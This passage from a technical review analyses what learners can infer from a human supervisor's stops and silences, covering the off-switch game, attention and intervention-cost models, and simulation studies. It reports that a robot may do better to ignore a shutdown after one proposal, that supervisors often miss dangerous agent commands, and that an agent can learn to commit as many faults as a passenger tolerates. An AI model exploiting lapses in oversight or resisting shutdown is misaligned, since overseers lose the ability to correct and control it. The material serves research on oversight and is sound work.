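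Learning was faster when both paths ended in the same state, because V is then the same on both sides and cancels out. Stops rarely have this advantage, because the stopped path and its continuation usually end in different states. In the mug example, the mug stays where it was at step four, while the continuation would have ended somewhere else.

A stop is also harder to interpret than the comparisons in that experiment, where the simulated people judged two visible stretches of path, so the learner could attach rewards to what they had seen. At step four, the supervisor has seen only the steps that both options share, and their rewards cancel. Her choice depends on what she expects from the remaining steps, so the stop is direct evidence about those expectations. It is evidence about her goals only if the learner assumes something about how she formed them, as Jeon and colleagues do when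 they ground "do nothing" in the robot's own plan.

If she takes over and brings the mug to the planned destination, part of this uncertainty is removed. Both paths end in the same place, so her beliefs about what happens after the delivery do not affect the comparison. Some uncertainty remains because she had to imagine the path she replaced.

### What one stop rules out when the plan is known

Even if the supervisor knew the arm's plan exactly and never made mistakes, one stop would rule out little. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

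This example uses three features: movement, coffee above the laptop, and coffee near a vase. The stop prevented six steps, all of which involved movement. Two of them would have carried the coffee above the laptop, and none would have carried it near the vase. If the features have weights *m*, *l* and *v*, the prevented steps were worth 6*m* + 2*l* + 0*v*, and the stop implies that this total is at most zero. With the step rewards used earlier, *m* = ⅓ and *l* = −3, the total is −4.

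The weight *v* drops out, so the learner can't infer anything about the vase from a stop before the laptop. The inequality doesn't settle the sign of *l* either, because someone with *m* = −1 and *l* = 2, who dislikes movement and likes seeing coffee above laptops, would also have stopped the arm. An inequality of this kind rules out exactly half of the possible directions for the weights, however many features there are.

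The general lemma is that the constraint from a stop always lies in the span of the feature vectors on that one trajectory, meaning that it can be built by scaling and adding those vectors.

Their proof compares the full path with the path cut off at the stop, although their formula for stops uses a frozen path of full length. The lemma holds in both versions because freezing only repeats a state already on the path.

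Their Proposition 1 is the earlier version of the result that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward function further than unlimited stops. Every stop is a special kind of comparison, so all comparisons together must rule out at least as much as all stops together. To show that they rule out strictly more, the proof relies on the lemma, since a comparison can bring in features from a second path. But the lemma concerns a single trajectory, and stops on other trajectories might supply the missing directions. The group's later paper on teaching in several environments, by Larian and colleagues, closes this gap by assuming that at least one comparison doesn't follow from all the stops combined, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption probably holds in most environments, but without it the argument shows only that comparisons rule out at least as much as stops.

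The experiments agree with the ranking, though the evidence is weaker for stops. In a two-by-three grid, *Learner and Teacher Perspectives* turned feedback on millions of random trajectories into constraints on two weights. Comparisons left the smallest region of candidate weights, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. But the simulation converted stops into a different constraint from the one in the theory. It identified unsafe states where the robot should stop and excluded any weights that gave those states a positive reward. The large region for stops therefore illustrates the proposition but doesn't really test it.

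In a second experiment, a robot in a gridworld estimated an upper bound on its own regret, scaled so that 0 means optimal behaviour and 1 means no better than random. Results were averaged over 20 random seeds. The bound was close to zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons it fell and then levelled off above zero, while corrections lowered it further and faster. With stops it rose and fell without settling, even after 40 stops. The robot was also bad at recognising when it had received enough stops, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.05, compared with 0.89 for demonstrations.

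The later paper extended its five-answer comparison to budgets from 1 to 20 answers, with 100 repeats of each. Stops did worst at every budget. They shrank the region of candidate rewards slowly and then hardly at all, because new stops kept cutting it in similar directions. Comparisons also left a wide region at first, but after 15 to 20 answers they had narrowed it nearly as much as demonstrations did.

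Stops don't always require the most environments for teaching. The lava task took 12 layouts to teach with stops and 7.5 with comparisons, but in simpler grids with random features, stops required 5.8 layouts and comparisons 6.3. But across all 50 lava layouts, including those used for teaching, stops left a mean regret of 0.188, while the other three types of feedback each left none.

Larian and colleagues also prove that a single environment can limit what feedback of any type can reveal. Suppose all the paths on one table come equally close to a vase. Changing the weight placed on the vase then changes no preference between those paths, so even unlimited feedback at that table cannot determine the weight. On a second table, where some paths pass the vase and others don't, a large enough change in the weight reverses a preference. A learner trained only on the first table can therefore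 match all of the supervisor's preferences there and still knock over her vase on the second.

### The outcome a stop prevents

The actual continuation is missing from the record because the stop prevented it. If the supervisor wrongly stays silent, the mug crosses the laptop and the spill shows that she should have stopped the arm. But if she stops an arm that would have cleared the laptop, there is no clean delivery to show that the stop was unnecessary.

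Suppose she watches 100 deliveries, stops 20 and lets 80 run, and two of those 80 end in a spill. Her record shows that she should have stopped those two, but not how many of the 20 stops were needless. Anywhere from none to all of them could have been, so without her the arm would have spilled between 2 and 22 times. Another thousand deliveries with the same pattern would leave the range at 2% to 22%. The deliveries she allowed can't be used to estimate how many stops were needless, because she presumably stopped the ones that looked dangerous, so those she allowed aren't a fair sample of those she stopped.

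A needless stop can also keep both the learner and the supervisor from discovering that it was needless. A learner that takes the stop as proof that a path is bad will avoid that path from then on. In the detour example, if the supervisor had waited one more step, she would have seen the mug turn away from the laptop, and she might have trusted the arm next time. Because she stopped it, she still expects the arm to take the straight path and may well press the button again at the same point. If she stops it three times because of this one uncorrected belief, a learner that multiplies the stops' likelihood ratios counts the same mistake three times.

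Outcomes don't reveal every wrong silence. If crossing the laptop causes a spill one time in twenty, 19 out of 20 careless silences will look fine. Some damage also appears too late for anyone to connect it with the silence, such as when a few drops corrode the keyboard over a month. But the advantage of silence is that these errors can eventually show up if people keep watching and keep records.

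Some of the missing information can be recovered. If the arm saves its plan when it is stopped, an engineer can rerun the plan with an empty mug and a cardboard laptop to see whether the arm would have kept clear of the laptop. Many learning systems instead assume what would have happened. A rerun provides an estimate of that, but it can't show what the supervisor was afraid of at step four. To find that out, someone has to ask her, preferably before she sees the rerun.

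## What silence reveals about approval and attention

When a supervisor does nothing, the action goes ahead, so the learner observes what she allowed but not why she allowed it. The off-switch game starts from the easiest case, in which she is watching, knows what the action is worth to her, and can stop it without penalty.

### The value of letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U. The robot doesn't, but its goal is to do whatever is best for her.

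A rational person lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and the robot values it at the average of that quantity over its beliefs about U:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting can't be worse than the other two choices, because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

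For example, the robot might believe that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −4 and 2. U is then positive one time in three, and when it is positive it averages 1.

| The robot's choice | Value in general | Value if U is uniform from −4 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | E[U] | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | E[max(U, 0)] | 1/3 |

The robot learns from either of her responses. If she stays silent, U must lie between 0 and 2, so its mean rises from −1 to 1. If she stops the robot, U must lie between −4 and 0, so the mean falls to −2. Silence moves the mean further here because the robot expected a stop.

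All of this depends on the person's choice responding to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such a person with a lightning strike, which can also switch a robot off but does so regardless of the action's value, so the robot has no reason to wait for it. The robot would also have no reason to wait for a person who tossed a coin to decide whether to press the button. Waiting for her would be worth half of −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

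To model people who make some mistakes, they use the same logistic rule as the stop model, though their β is the inverse of the rationality coefficient. With the coefficient at 1, waiting in this example is worth about 0.14. At 0.5, it is worth about −0.07, so the robot should switch itself off. Their illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

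*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops the assumption that the game lasts one round. If a robot has 100 rounds and the person tells it to shut off after its first proposal, it has learned only that this proposal was bad, so it does better to stay on and propose something else. That changes if she also has a "wait" button, because the robot can then infer from her choosing "off" that she expects nothing better in later rounds.

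The same essay points out that a robot will learn something false if it treats a mistaken approval as rational. The essay also drops the assumption that feedback takes none of the person's time. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be practically useless, so a robot that takes the person's time into account will sometimes act without asking. In those cases the robot learns nothing from the absence of a stop, because the person never had the chance to object.

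### When she can't see everything she is allowing

The person in the original game knows exactly what she is allowing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the AI assistant different information. In its File Deletion Game, the assistant has some code that may delete her files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

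| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she decides based on the average value of running the code on each version. On version 1.0 that average is −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she lets it run. Together they earn 1 on average. But half of the code she lets run is legacy code worth −1, which she would have stopped if she had known. The assistant can therefore infer from her letting the code run that it looked worthwhile given what she could see, but not that this particular code was good for her.

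The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks permission only when the code is modern. This plan earns 7/4 on average, more than any other. If she knows the plan, she can infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, so when she lets it run, she knows she is allowing something worth +5. What the assistant can infer from the same response therefore depends on when it asks. Garber and colleagues keep the other simplifying assumptions, which are that the person is rational, there is only one decision and feedback is free.

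For the robot arm, the hidden information is its plan. The previous example of a misread stop can be reversed, so that the arm plans the straight path across the laptop while the supervisor expects the detour. She stays silent at step four with probability 0.731 if the laptop matters to her (an expected gain of 1) and 0.047 if she dislikes detours (an expected loss of 3), so her silence favours "the laptop matters" by about 15 to 1. A learner that wrongly assumes she foresaw the straight path will instead calculate odds of 49 to 1 for "dislikes detours".

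### Adding attention to the model

The 49 to 1 ratio also appears when there is no confusion about the plan. In the basic mug example, with β = 1, continuing is worth −4 if the laptop matters and +2 if it doesn't. A supervisor who cares about the laptop stays silent with probability 0.018, and one who doesn't care stays silent with probability 0.881, so silence favours the conclusion that the supervisor doesn't care by about 49 to 1. A stop favours the opposite conclusion by only 8.2 to 1.

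In the plain choice model, doing nothing is much stronger evidence than pressing the button. After one uninterrupted crossing, a learner that started with even odds would be 98% sure that the laptop doesn't matter. This is because the model assumes that someone who cared would almost certainly have pressed the button, which also assumes that she was looking.

The attention rate *a* is the probability that the supervisor is watching and able to respond at a given moment. If she can press the button only when she is attentive, then

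P(stop) = *a* × P(stop if attentive)

P(silence) = 1 − *a* × P(stop if attentive)

With an attention rate of 0.3, the probability of a stop is 0.295 if the laptop matters and 0.036 if it doesn't, so the ratio is still 8.2. The probability of silence is 0.705 if it matters and 0.964 if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.37. One silent crossing now lowers the probability that the laptop matters from 50% to 42%.

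The attention rate drops out of the stop's ratio because it multiplies both probabilities. Anyone who presses the button was attentive, so the learner needn't ask how often she is. Silence mixes the moments when she watched and was content with the 70% when she would have let anything pass. Those inattentive moments are equally common under both hypotheses and dilute the rest. (The heavy-sleeping dog from the henhouse example has the same effect on a quiet night.)

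| Attention rate | A stop favours "matters" by | Silence favours "does not matter" by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 8.2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 to 1 | 1.37 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 |

Even a one-in-a-hundred lapse in attention reduces the ratio for silence by about a third. When the attention rate *a* is below about 0.91, silence is weaker evidence than a stop. Higher stakes can't make up for the loss, because the ratio for silence cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.3 the limit is 1.43, even if the laptop holds the only copy of her thesis.

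The result for the stop button no longer holds if some presses are accidental. If somebody leans on the button in 5% of runs, regardless of who is watching or what the arm is doing, the stop's ratio falls from 8.2 to 3.9 at an attention rate of 0.3. With a supervisor who always watches, it falls only to 6.0, because accidents then make up a smaller share of all presses. The ratio for silence doesn't change, because accidents remove 5% of silent runs under both hypotheses. Inattention, by contrast, weakens the evidence from silence without changing the ratio for stops.

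The cancellation also requires the supervisor to be equally attentive whether or not the laptop matters to her, which is doubtful. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 12 regular users of generative AI, found that people checked the output less closely when they thought little was at stake. If the supervisor watches 60% of the time when the laptop matters to her and 30% when it doesn't, a stop favours the hypothesis that it matters by about 16 to 1, and silence favours the hypothesis that it doesn't by 2.3 to 1. Both responses become more informative, but only to a learner that knows how her attention depends on the stakes.

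### Ten silences in a row

A ratio of 1.37 is small, but its effect can become large over many silences. If the arm crosses the laptop ten times and nobody stops it, a learner that multiplies the ratios gets 1.37 to the tenth power, or about 23 to 1. The probability that the laptop matters falls from 50% to about 4%.

That calculation assumes that the supervisor's attention is decided afresh on every run, as if she rolled a die each time the arm picked up a mug. She may instead have gone to answer email before the first run and stayed there. In the extreme case she watches either all ten runs, with probability 0.3, or none of them. The probability of ten silences is then

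- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.018¹⁰, or 0.700, if the laptop matters
- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.881¹⁰, or 0.784, if it doesn't.

The ratio is about 1.12 to 1, and the probability that the laptop matters falls only to 47%.

Ten silences are now weaker evidence of approval than one. With β = 1, even a supervisor who doesn't mind the crossing presses the button about one time in eight. If such a supervisor were paying attention, she would probably press it at least once in ten runs, so an unbroken silence mostly suggests that nobody was there. If she never made mistakes, the ratio would be 1.43 after one run and stay there however many runs followed.

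Multiplying the ratios is therefore wrong whenever her inattention, or a mistake such as expecting the detour every time, carries over from one run to the next.

Real attention presumably lies between the two extremes, in spells that last for several runs. It may also decline because the agent has been doing well. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people handle permission requests from software agents, paid less attention as the requests became familiar. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who at first examined the system's work but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. For supervisors like these, part of the reason for silence on the fiftieth run is that the first 49 went well. Even if the arm changed its plan on run 50, the learner would still count the silence in its favour.

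A learner that can't tell how long a person's spells of attention or inattention last would do better to treat a silent session as close to a single observation. It would learn slowly from people who were watching, but if it counted each moment of silence as separate evidence, it could become nearly certain about the wishes of someone who was out of the room.

### The cost of pressing the button

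Suppose she is certainly watching and knows what the arm will do. Pressing the button may still be inconvenient, because she has to put down her own work and restart the arm, and the coffee arrives late. Her intervention threshold is how much worse than the alternative the agent's behaviour must look before she presses the button.

If pressing the button in the off-switch game lowers the human's payoff by 1, she allows any action whose value to her, U, is above −1, rather than only those above 0. With U uniform from −4 to 2, her silence raises the mean of U to 0.5 rather than 1, and she would have preferred to prevent a third of the actions she allows. Even when the learner knows that she was attentive, her silence shows only that she expected a smaller loss from the action than from intervening. If the robot counts her loss from pressing the button as its own, waiting is worth −0.25 and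 it does better to switch itself off.

The cost also changes what a stop is worth as evidence. In the mug example, with an attentive supervisor and β = 1, subtracting the cost from the reward of freezing gives these ratios:

| Cost of pressing the button | A stop favours "matters" by | Silence favours "does not matter" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 49 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |
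| 4 | 202 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 6 | 355 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |

A stop is stronger evidence of disapproval when it takes effort, because people rarely make an effort to stop a crossing they don't mind. Silence becomes weaker evidence of approval as stopping takes more effort. If the button is across the room, a supervisor who would hate to lose the laptop may still risk it.

In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the cost of intervening sets the threshold. The probability that a person takes over is

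Φ(value of her own action − average value of what she expects the robot to do − *c*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* is the effort of taking over. If her own action would be better by 1, she takes over with probability 0.84 when *c* is 0 and 0.16 when *c* is 2. They illustrate the role of the stakes with a robot arm moving fast towards a jar on the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The comparison uses what she expects the robot to do, not what it is about to do, since people usually have to decide before they see the action.

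The formula has no attention term, so a supervisor who has looked away appears to be satisfied or to have a high threshold. Low attention and a high threshold are easy to confuse if the learner only ever sees one kind of fault. For example, one supervisor might always watch but have a threshold of 4 for pressing the button, while another has a threshold of 0 but watches only half the time. Both stop the crossing worth −4 on about half the runs. When the arm is about to do something worth −10, the first supervisor stops it 99.8% of the time and the second still stops it only half the time. Rare, serious faults can therefore distinguish a high threshold from low attention, but waiting for them to happen risks harm.

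### Telling the reasons apart

At least five states of mind can lie behind the same silence:

- **Approval:** she is watching and would rather the arm carried on than froze.
- **Tolerance:** she would rather it froze, but not by enough to act.
- **Trust:** she hasn't judged this crossing at all and relies on the arm's record.
- **Uncertainty:** she is watching but can't tell whether the crossing is a mistake, and may be waiting to see.
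- **Inattention:** she hasn't noticed the crossing or couldn't have reached the button.

The comparison that the plain choice model draws from silence is justified only if the silence comes from approval. Someone who cares a great deal about the laptop may also stay silent because she is uncertain. If she thinks the straight path and the detour are equally likely and has to decide immediately, continuing is worth −1.5 on average, so stopping is better. If she can watch for the turn and still stop the arm in time, waiting is worth 0.5, the average of +1 for the detour and 0 for stopping. With β = 1, being able to wait raises the probability that she stays silent at step four from 0.18 to 0.62. Her silence then means that she has put off the decision, and it doesn't show whether she approves of the crossing.

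Further observations can help to separate these reasons. The table gives what the definitions lead one to expect, and real people will be less neat:

| Reason for silence | Gaze | A serious fault planted as a test | Past stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | on the arm | she stops it | she has stopped worse paths, but not this one |
| Tolerance | on the arm | she stops it | she has stopped large faults, and small ones when it was easy |
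| Trust | brief checks | she may miss it | frequent at first, then fewer as the arm's record improved |
| Uncertainty | on the arm | she stops it if she recognises it | often late, once the outcome was clear |
| Inattention | elsewhere, or on the arm without taking it in | she misses it | none during the same spell |

Gaze helps by changing the learner's estimate of the attention rate. If seeing her eyes on the arm raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio for silence would rise from 1.37 to 7.7. But a person can look without checking. Dissanayake and colleagues also ran a controlled study in which 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. The participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran checks too general to expose the fault, and some misread evidence of it.

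People can also focus on the wrong thing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent that operated web pages containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but the participants narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the page around it. Likewise, a supervisor watching the mug may be able to judge its path well but fail to notice that the arm's elbow is about to knock a vase off the table.

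A gaze record also doesn't show why someone looked away. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded the eye movements of people watching two robots on a screen, then replayed the gaze shifts so that the viewers could give their reasons. A supervisor who glances from the arm to her phone may be bored, or she may have just decided that the mug will clear the laptop.

A more direct test is a probe, in which someone plants a fault that any attentive supervisor would stop and records whether the supervisor stops it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large probe with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. The agent asks for permission before running commands, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of these requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session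 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers approved the command explicitly, which ought to mean more than doing nothing. But even if they never rejected a safe command, an approval in that study would favour "safe" over "dangerous" by only 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16 to 1. The company was arguing for an automatic check to replace human approval, and the testers had no real projects at risk, so they may have rejected fewer dangerous commands than people guarding their own files would. The fall in the rejection rate within sessions is harder to explain this way, because the stakes were as artificial at the beginning as at the end.

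Testing one supervisor is much less precise than testing a thousand. If she catches three planted faults out of ten, the best estimate of her attention rate is 0.3, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. Across that range, her silence during a crossing of the laptop favours "does not matter" by between 1.06 to 1 and 2.6 to 1. Planting more faults would narrow the interval, but she would also learn to expect them and might then watch more closely than usual.

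Collecting past stops takes no extra effort. In the extreme case where attention lasts the whole session, a single deliberate stop proves she was watching, and every silent crossing in that session regains its full ratio of 49 to 1. Past stops also help separate trust from neglect. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reporting on a study by Anthropic, describes experienced users who leave more steps to automatic approval than newcomers do, yet interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The silence of someone with that history deserves more weight than the silence of someone who has never stopped the agent. But a history without stops is ambiguous, because the agent may never have done anything worth stopping.

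None of these observations easily separates approval from tolerance, because in both cases she is watching and would stop a serious fault. Tolerance is common enough to matter. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people who supervised an exploring robot explained when they stepped in. One gave it enough time to explore by itself before intervening over its inefficient navigation, and another followed a timing rule that gave it a while to sort out a problem. A learner that took the first supervisor's early silence as approval would have concluded that this supervisor liked inefficient navigation.

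Making it easier to stop the crossing distinguishes approval from tolerance. Moving the button from across the room to the supervisor's hand might reduce the effort of pressing it from 4 to 0. If she had been tolerating a crossing worth −4 to her, the probability that she stops it would rise from 0.5 to 0.98. If the crossing is worth +2 to her, the probability would rise only from 0.002 to 0.12, and most of those presses would be mistakes.

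## Simulation studies of learning from stops

Four simulation studies have tested learners that receive stops and little else, and each gives the simulated supervisor a different reason for stopping. In a 2022 study by Ghosal and colleagues, the supervisor tries to pick the most valuable stopping time but sometimes makes mistakes. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023), the supervisor reacts to danger ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), the supervisor stops the learner when too many faults have built up. In a February 2026 study by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor stops any action much worse than the best one available.

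| Study | Why the simulated supervisor stops | What the learner has besides stops and silence | Where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | this stopping time is worth more to her than the others | answers from a calibration phase | a grid of coloured tiles |
| Poletti and colleagues | she expects danger ahead | the reward for the task | a plane with a goal and five hazards |
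| Tennenholtz and colleagues | past faults have added up | the reward for the task | a driving game and four small arcade games |
| Pronovost and colleagues | the action is much worse than the best one | a policy that can already do part of the task | a lander and two running robots |

### Trusting the supervisor too much

Ghosal and colleagues studied how much harm assuming the wrong β does. Their agent moved through a 10-by-10 grid towards a goal in one corner, and the unknown reward function gave each of four tile colours a value. The simulated person saw a planned path and chose when to stop it, using the stopping-time model described earlier. After five such choices, the learner updated its belief over 1,000 candidate reward functions and planned with the average reward function under that belief. Ghosal and colleagues then measured regret, where 1 again means no better than random.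 They ran the same experiment with demonstrations and comparisons.

The simulations compared three learners. One always assumed β = 1, and another was given the true value. The third estimated β in a calibration phase, in which the person gave feedback on four reward functions that the learner had already been given, by choosing the value that made her feedback most probable. For stops, this estimate was off by only 0.048 on average.

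The calibrated learner did about as well as the one that knew β. The learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was less reliable than assumed, but only slightly worse when she was more reliable.

The mug example shows why the two errors differ. Suppose the laptop doesn't matter to a careless supervisor whose true β is 0.5. If she chooses only between stopping and continuing, she stops the crossing by mistake 27% of the time. After such a stop, a learner that assumes β = 2 will be 98% sure that the laptop matters. If her true β is 2 and the learner assumes 0.5, she makes this mistake less than 2% of the time, and when she does, the learner is only 77% sure that the laptop matters.

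Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choice, whatever β the learner assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β grows. They therefore advise assuming a low β when no good estimate is available. Assuming a low β made the estimated tile values less accurate, but the agent behaved about as well.

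Calibration corrects for random mistakes better than for systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated a person who gave too little weight to later rewards. Estimating β helped when she gave comparisons, but when she gave stops the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was unreliable (low β), and less informative when the person was reliable (high β). Larian and colleagues later ranked stops below the other types of feedback, but their theory assumed perfectly reliable people, so the order could differ for people who make many mistakes.

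The evidence that calibration helps with stops comes entirely from simulations, because the user study in the 2022 paper didn't include stops. Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five reward functions shown on screen. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, since the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the person pressed nothing. Estimating β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons alone (p = 0.34).

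### Stopping because of danger ahead

Poletti and colleagues give the agent an easier problem. It can see the reward for its task and has to learn only which states are dangerous. Their formula is

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected danger from here on)

The expected danger is the sum of the dangers at the current step and every later one, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before it. Both numbers describe how cautious the supervisor is. With γ = 0.8, a hazard five steps away counts about a third as much as one at the current step.

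The learner attributes a stop to the state the agent was in and the states its policy would have led to. Past states don't appear in this formula. If the supervisor stops the mug at step four, the learner raises its estimate of the danger at steps five and six, when the mug would have been above the laptop, and doesn't change its estimates for steps one to four.

Poletti and colleagues write that the policy in the formula may be the agent's own or the one the supervisor believes it has. But the learner's records pair each stopped state with the policy the agent was running. If the agent is following a detour and the supervisor stops it because she expects it to take the straight path, a learner using these records will conclude that the detour is dangerous.

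The formula also leaves out any comparison with a freeze. The environment resets after a stop, and the probability of stopping depends only on danger, so the supervisor is equally likely to stop a risky delivery whether or not she badly wants her coffee. Danger can't be negative, so she never stops an agent with no danger ahead. A learner that assumes this must infer a hazard even from an accidental press.

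To estimate the danger, the learner keeps one dataset of stops and another of trajectories that nobody stopped. It describes each state by features from a neural network that the agent has already trained on the task, and uses a sampling method to find feature weights that fit both datasets. The agent then maximises its reward minus the estimated danger.

Poletti and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for studying safe learning. A point-shaped agent had to reach a goal while avoiding five fixed hazards. They trained three standard agents for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 rounds without any information about hazards. They trained a fourth for 500 rounds and then let it interact 100 times with a simulated supervisor, who gave ten pieces of feedback each time. The fourth agent collected about five times as much reward as the best standard agent.

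That result is hard to interpret. The standard agents had learned to reach the goal as fast as possible, and it isn't obvious why learning to avoid hazards should multiply an agent's reward by five. Poletti and colleagues also plotted the danger each agent encountered and report that the standard agents always did worse. But they didn't compare their method with another way of learning from stops, and an agent that only avoided the places where the supervisor had stopped it might have done just as well.

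The researchers also surveyed 100 volunteers, who watched nine recorded episodes of a standard agent and reported whether and when they would stop it. The researchers compared the answers with the stop times their formula produced for four values of γ. In three of the four episodes they plotted, at least one of those values gave a time close to the median answer. Testing four values made a close match more likely, and the value used in the training experiment, 0.8, wasn't among them.

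### Stopping because of past faults

A supervisor may also stop an agent because of what it has already done, as in *MAVRL*. Tennenholtz and colleagues model a passenger who puts up with a few mistakes by a self-driving car but becomes more likely to end the ride with each one. Every step has a cost that the agent can't see, and after each step

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total cost so far − *b*)))

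where *b* represents the passenger's patience. A cost can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes. After a stop the episode is over and the agent collects no more reward.

Their model and Poletti and colleagues' make nearly opposite predictions in the mug example. Suppose each step above the laptop costs 3 and everything else costs nothing, with α = 1, γ = 0.8 and *b* = 4. If the laptop matters and the supervisor hasn't stopped the arm yet, her chance of stopping it at each moment is:

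| The arm has just finished | Because of danger ahead | Because of past faults |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4, just before the laptop | 0.995 | 0.018 |
| Step 5, above the laptop | 0.950 | 0.269 |
| Step 6, with the laptop behind it | 0 | 0.881 |

If the supervisor stops the arm after step six, a learner that assumes she reacts to danger ahead has to look for a hazard further along the path. A learner that assumes she reacts to past faults will favour the hypothesis that the laptop matters by about 36 to 1.

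If the supervisor stops the robot for something it has already done, the learner doesn't need to know what she expected, because the faults are all in the recorded run. But it still has to work out which of them she objected to. If the arm tilted the mug and also crossed the laptop, one stop doesn't show which fault prompted it, so the learner needs other runs in which only one of them happened.

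Tennenholtz and colleagues use every step without a stop as evidence. They prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slow when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more fault then hardly changes the probability of a stop. With the numbers above, a fifth step over the laptop would raise that probability only from 0.9997 to 0.99998.

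The same rule can give silence far too much weight. If the arm crosses the laptop and completes all ten steps without a stop, the model favours "the laptop doesn't matter" by about 51,000 to 1. This is because the model has no attention rate, so every step without a stop after the crossing counts as new evidence.

Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game, Backseat Driver, in which the agent earns reward for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, a simulated passenger dislikes the car collecting coins, and the agent can learn this only from her stops. She forgets each fault after the agent makes 30 decisions.

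Their practical method trains three neural networks to estimate the hidden costs. It gives the agent the lowest of the three estimates so that the agent doesn't avoid actions that may be harmless. It also gives less weight to future reward when a stop is likely, since the agent may be stopped before receiving it. They compared this method with a standard learner, a learner with a memory of earlier steps, and a learner that lost a fixed amount of reward at each stop.

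For the second version of the game, five people watched recordings of agents and ended the ride in situations of "continual discomfort", which gave 512 examples of stops. The researchers fitted a model to these examples and used it as the passenger. The average rewards were:

| Learner | Passenger who dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on five people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 5.3 | 4.9 |
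| Learner with a memory | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimated costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Estimated costs, also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Tennenholtz and colleagues write that estimating the costs doubled the reward of the best alternative in the coin task, but their results table shows a 47% gain, from 5.9 to 8.7. With the passenger modelled on people, the basic method did only slightly better than the fixed penalty, by less than the variation between training runs. The version that subtracted the estimated costs did much better there, but it lost most of its advantage in the coin task.

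In four small arcade games, the best version of their method beat the best alternative by 80% to 410%. The method also worked fairly well with a wrong assumption about how long the passenger remembered faults. The learner still earned 7.2 in the coin task when the assumed time was half the true one, and 8.3 when it was double.

These scores measure how well the agent drives under threat of being stopped, which isn't the same as doing what the passenger wants. In the basic method, a fault matters only because it may cut off future reward. On the last step of an episode, no future reward remains, so the agent can take a coin freely. It can also take more coins once the passenger has forgotten the earlier ones. The agent may therefore learn how many faults she will tolerate and commit that many. Subtracting the estimated costs from the reward addresses this because each fault then lowers the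 reward, even if it doesn't lead to a stop.

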